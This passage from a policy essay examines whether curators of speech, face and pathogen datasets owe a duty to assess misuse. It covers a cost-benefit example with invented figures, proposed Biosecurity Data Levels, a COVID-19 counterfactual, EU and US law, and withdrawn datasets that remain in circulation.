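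In an example with invented figures, two curators release speech data. A volunteer archive releases 500 hours of recordings, and a funded laboratory releases 50,000 hours, cleaned and sorted by speaker. Over ten years, the archive's release has a 0.1 per cent chance of contributing decisively to frauds worth £1 million, so its expected harm is £1,000. The laboratory's release has a 2 per cent chance of contributing decisively to frauds worth £50 million, so its expected harm is £1 million.

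| Precaution | Share of harm prevented | Archive: benefit and cost | Laboratory: benefit and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment and datasheet | 10% | £100 against £80: owed | £100,000 against £5,000: owed |
| Gated access | 25% | £250 against £6,000: not owed | £250,000 against £90,000: owed |
| Ten years of monitoring | 5% | £50 against £10,000: not owed | £50,000 against £120,000: not owed |

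Based on these numbers, the archive should have one person spend four hours looking for possible misuse, and the laboratory should spend much longer, but neither has to track how its data is used for a decade.

The result for gating depends on uncertain estimates. The laboratory should spend the £90,000 only if the probability of harm exceeds 90,000 / (0.25 × 50,000,000), or 0.72 per cent, and nobody can tell a 2 per cent chance of such harm from a 0.5 per cent chance. The share of harm prevented is just as uncertain. If fraudsters can easily use models trained on podcasts, gating might prevent 2 per cent of the harm instead of 25 per cent, and would not be worth the cost. The rule is more useful when the expected benefit is far above or below the cost. It clearly supports an hour's thought before almost any release of voice data, and clearly rules out an access committee for an archive of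 500 hours.

The rule doesn't fit some duties, such as warning contributors about voice cloning. The warning may prevent no fraud, because most contributors will record anyway, but it lets them make an informed choice, so a small P × L doesn't justify skipping it. The rule also ignores who pays. The laboratory bears the cost of gating while strangers get the benefit, and an archive with £2,000 can't buy a £6,000 precaution even when the rule requires it. In that case the archive's funder would have to pay, or the archive might hold back the riskiest part of the data.

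### Biosecurity Data Levels

For data about dangerous viruses, L and s are both large. L is large because the possible loss is a pandemic, and s is large because a developer who can't get the data has few substitutes, as the experiments on withheld viral sequences suggest. Precautions that would be absurd for LibriVox's audiobooks might therefore be justified for this data.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

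| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Added technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, detection of unusual activity, limits on download speed |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks that trace leaks |
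| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Work inside a secure facility, decoy records |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Users screened in advance | Fuller records of origin, facial recognition |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a trusted research environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. This secure computer system would run the programs on the data and release only checked results. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous material would stay inside. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but nobody has tried it with very large AI training runs.

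Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. The rules would cover only newly created data, partly because data already on the web can't be recalled. This leaves a considerable gap at level 1, because scientists have been publishing viral sequences for decades. The higher levels depend more on experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. Controls could achieve more there because much of that work has yet to be done.

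The proposal takes some decisions away from curators. A scientist would classify her planned data with a simple tool before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and she could appeal to an independent body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues think earlier rules failed because they required non-experts to answer vague questions, such as whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They want lists of virus families, types of data and quantities instead. They don't want funders, or scientists' own institutions, to make the final decision on research they have a stake in.

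A general duty to foresee misuse would leave each curator to judge foreseeability alone, so a cautious laboratory would restrict harmless data while a careless one published something dangerous. A central list of what to restrict would replace thousands of private guesses with a public one that experts can correct. But a detailed list is possible only for a narrow field that specialists have argued about for decades, not for everything that volunteers upload.

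The classification also assumes that data mainly enables capabilities close to its own content, an assumption Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. Some models already predict how well a virus will fare from sequences alone. If models get good enough at working out behaviour from sequences, restricting data from behavioural experiments will achieve much less, and the levels will need redrawing.

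### The COVID-19 test

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, points out that scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech chose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March.

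Much of that laboratory work would probably have belonged at level 3 or 4. The proposal allows for this by lifting restrictions during a significant outbreak. But in January nobody knew how significant the outbreak was. An expert panel would have had to decide before the evidence came in, and it might not have been able to meet in time.

The damage would have varied with the type of data. The genome alone would probably have been at level 1, where a vaccine company could have got it through managed access. Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's sequence by 13 January, three days after the genome was published, so even a short queue would have mattered. But a working system could have given them access the same day. The laboratory studies would have reached people more slowly, and researchers at small institutions without accreditation would have waited longest. The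 vaccine designers also drew on years of work on earlier coronaviruses, and the rules might have covered some of that work had they existed then.

An exception that starts automatically would avoid the meeting. It could begin, for instance, when a country reports an unexplained cluster of human disease to the World Health Organization, and lapse unless the board renews it. The organisation learned of the cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, so restrictions would have lifted ten days before the genome appeared. The drawback is that data about a dangerous new virus would become public by default, and stay public even if the outbreak died out. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* acknowledges that openness is most valuable when the case for restriction is strongest.

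### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in almost the same words as the argument for a curator's duty, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The duty to evaluate such misuse falls on the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, and not on whoever released a dataset the provider used. A general voice-cloning model is probably not high-risk under the Act, though its provider must mark the synthetic audio so that software can detect it. The Act's preamble encourages, but does not require, curators who share data freely to provide documentation such as datasheets.

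The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 for most uses. Many providers may therefore not have to comply yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Two limits protect most curators. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and under its preamble, information, such as the content of a media file, is not a product. If a company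 builds free software into something it sells and the software is defective, the company is liable, not the volunteer who wrote it. A paid, continuous supply of data may be different, since the preamble lists live traffic data for a navigation system as a service that can count as part of a product.

None of this would help the mother get her £5,000 back, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

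In the United States, no federal law appears to impose a general duty on curators to assess misuse. The rules for biology mostly apply through funding. NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, says institutions must follow its current guidelines on genetic engineering as a condition of its grants. It has drafted a broader policy for all research involving biohazards. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the public had until 19 October to respond, and the current guidelines stay in force until NIH finalises the new policy. Both the guidelines and the draft policy cover laboratory safety rather than the release of data.

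Other federal rules also cover only federally funded work. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* raises this problem for the screening of synthetic DNA orders, a control much further downstream than a dataset. A new policy on risky pathogen research has the same limit, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear its vague wording will confuse people. In the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed enforcing the data levels through grant conditions or a mandatory federal regime.

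| Rule | Who has the duty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, foreseeable misuse | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Law, but the Commission proposed a delay for most uses |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software companies | Covers products marketed after 9 December |
| NIH guidelines on genetic engineering | Institutions with NIH support | In force, with a replacement in draft |
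| Biosecurity Data Levels | Scientists who create certain new pathogen data | Proposal only |

Two proposals in Congress, neither of them law, take different approaches. Senator Todd Young's bill would give researchers a single entry point to high-quality biological data while keeping existing privacy protections, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026). A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

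### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

A curator who fails to foresee misuse may not be able to stop it later by withdrawing the data. Duke and Microsoft took down DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, after critics exposed how people were using the datasets. Peng and colleagues then checked about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. In papers published in 2020 alone, they found 73 uses of the Duke data and 54 of Microsoft's. If the sample was typical, the full numbers for that year were around 365 and 270.

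Most of this use came through derivatives. Two public archives still offered Microsoft's original images, and five derived datasets still contained them. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 GitHub projects had released models trained on the images under licences that permit commercial use.

The withdrawals were also poorly explained. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of Duke's curators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not on the dataset's page, which stopped working. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came with no stated reason. A researcher who finds a dead link can't tell whether the curator withdrew the dataset deliberately or let the website lapse.

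Newer work suggests that little has changed. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that most of the best-known face datasets are no longer available from their original sources, but that people frequently redistribute them. *FunFace* (2026) presents a method for recognising faces in poor-quality images and reports results from data derived from Microsoft's withdrawn dataset. Its ethics statement acknowledges the withdrawal and includes a promise not to redistribute the dataset. The paper uses the derived data to allow fair comparison with earlier work, which gives later researchers the same reason to use it.

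*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a collection of 99,928 face images of 2,069 people, selected from a pool of nearly 70 million images that included MegaFace and a cleaned-up version of Microsoft's data. The collection is for testing software that makes faces unrecognisable, so old surveillance data now helps to measure a defence against surveillance. A wedding guest in the data might well approve of that use, but nobody has asked her, and another copy of her photo may be in circulation.

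Science has the same trouble with retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one large collection of research papers for training language models contains about 12,229 retracted ones, 79 per cent of them without a warning. Software could add most of the missing warnings because retraction notices are public and fairly standardised, but datasets have no comparable system.

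Ciston (2025), in a guide for people who work with datasets, suggests that researchers keep using harmful ones because they seem efficient, because colleagues use them, or because they are easy to get. A curator can weaken the last two reasons by replacing the dataset with a page that explains its removal and asks people not to use copies, and conferences can refuse papers that ignore that request. But if the dataset disappears completely, critics can no longer examine data that shaped systems still in use.

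Assessing a dataset before release is important because the curator can still change the data or hold it back, but one assessment isn't enough. Researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 to test face recognition software, which was then too poor for practical use. Serious ethical objections came more than ten years later, after the software had improved. The curators added a disclaimer in 2019, but Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems being advertised with their scores on the dataset. They therefore want curators, conferences and users to share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life.

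### Should the duty fall on model developers instead?

Developers are often better placed to prevent misuse. They can test what a finished model does, while a curator has to imagine it. They can add a watermark, require proof that a speaker has consented, or ban customers who turn out to be fraudsters. Many also have far more money than curators. A duty on developers also applies whatever data they use. F5-TTS's main model was trained on Emilia, so even perfect foresight by LibriSpeech's curators would hardly have affected it. If the aim is to prevent voice fraud at the lowest cost, developers should bear most of the burden.

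Biosecurity experts also focused on developers at first. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues asked governments to evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary. Two years later, several of them proposed controls on data. One reason is that careful developers can't stop others from being careless. The makers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but they published the model. Other researchers trained it further on sequences from such viruses, and it became better at predicting features of human viruses. If both the model and the omitted data are public, others can undo the developer's precaution in this way.

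A second reason, Axios reports, is that without expert guidance on which data is dangerous, developers who want to be careful have to guess what to leave out. Curators and a public classification could spare each of them the guesswork.

Developers can also take a middle way by keeping a model on their own servers and letting people use it under supervision. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes such a plan from NTI's biosecurity programme, with four levels of risk and stricter checks on users at each higher level. Its author, who sits on a university promotion committee, doubts that academics will adopt it. Committees took years to learn to reward open software, and most would give little credit for a model that few people are allowed to use. Hosting a model also costs money long after the grant runs out. Curators who restrict access to their data face the same disincentives, so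 a duty on either group will probably need support from funders. Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report from August 2026, recommends both compulsory testing by the developers of high-risk AI and a federal office to oversee biological datasets.

Sometimes data can be misused without any developer's involvement. A poacher with the exact coordinates of a rare orchid doesn't need a model, and a stalker can look through a face dataset by eye. Only the people who publish such data can prevent that. The same may be true of brain recordings, because they have already left the strict research setting that Hanley and colleagues describe by the time a commercial developer has a duty to assess its model.

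Developers who publish their weights are in much the same position as curators. Arata and Kurihara could not recall their voice model once people had downloaded it, just as OpenSLR could not recall LibriSpeech. A duty on developers would have to apply before that point, and it would raise the same question of cost for a two-person team as for a volunteer archive.
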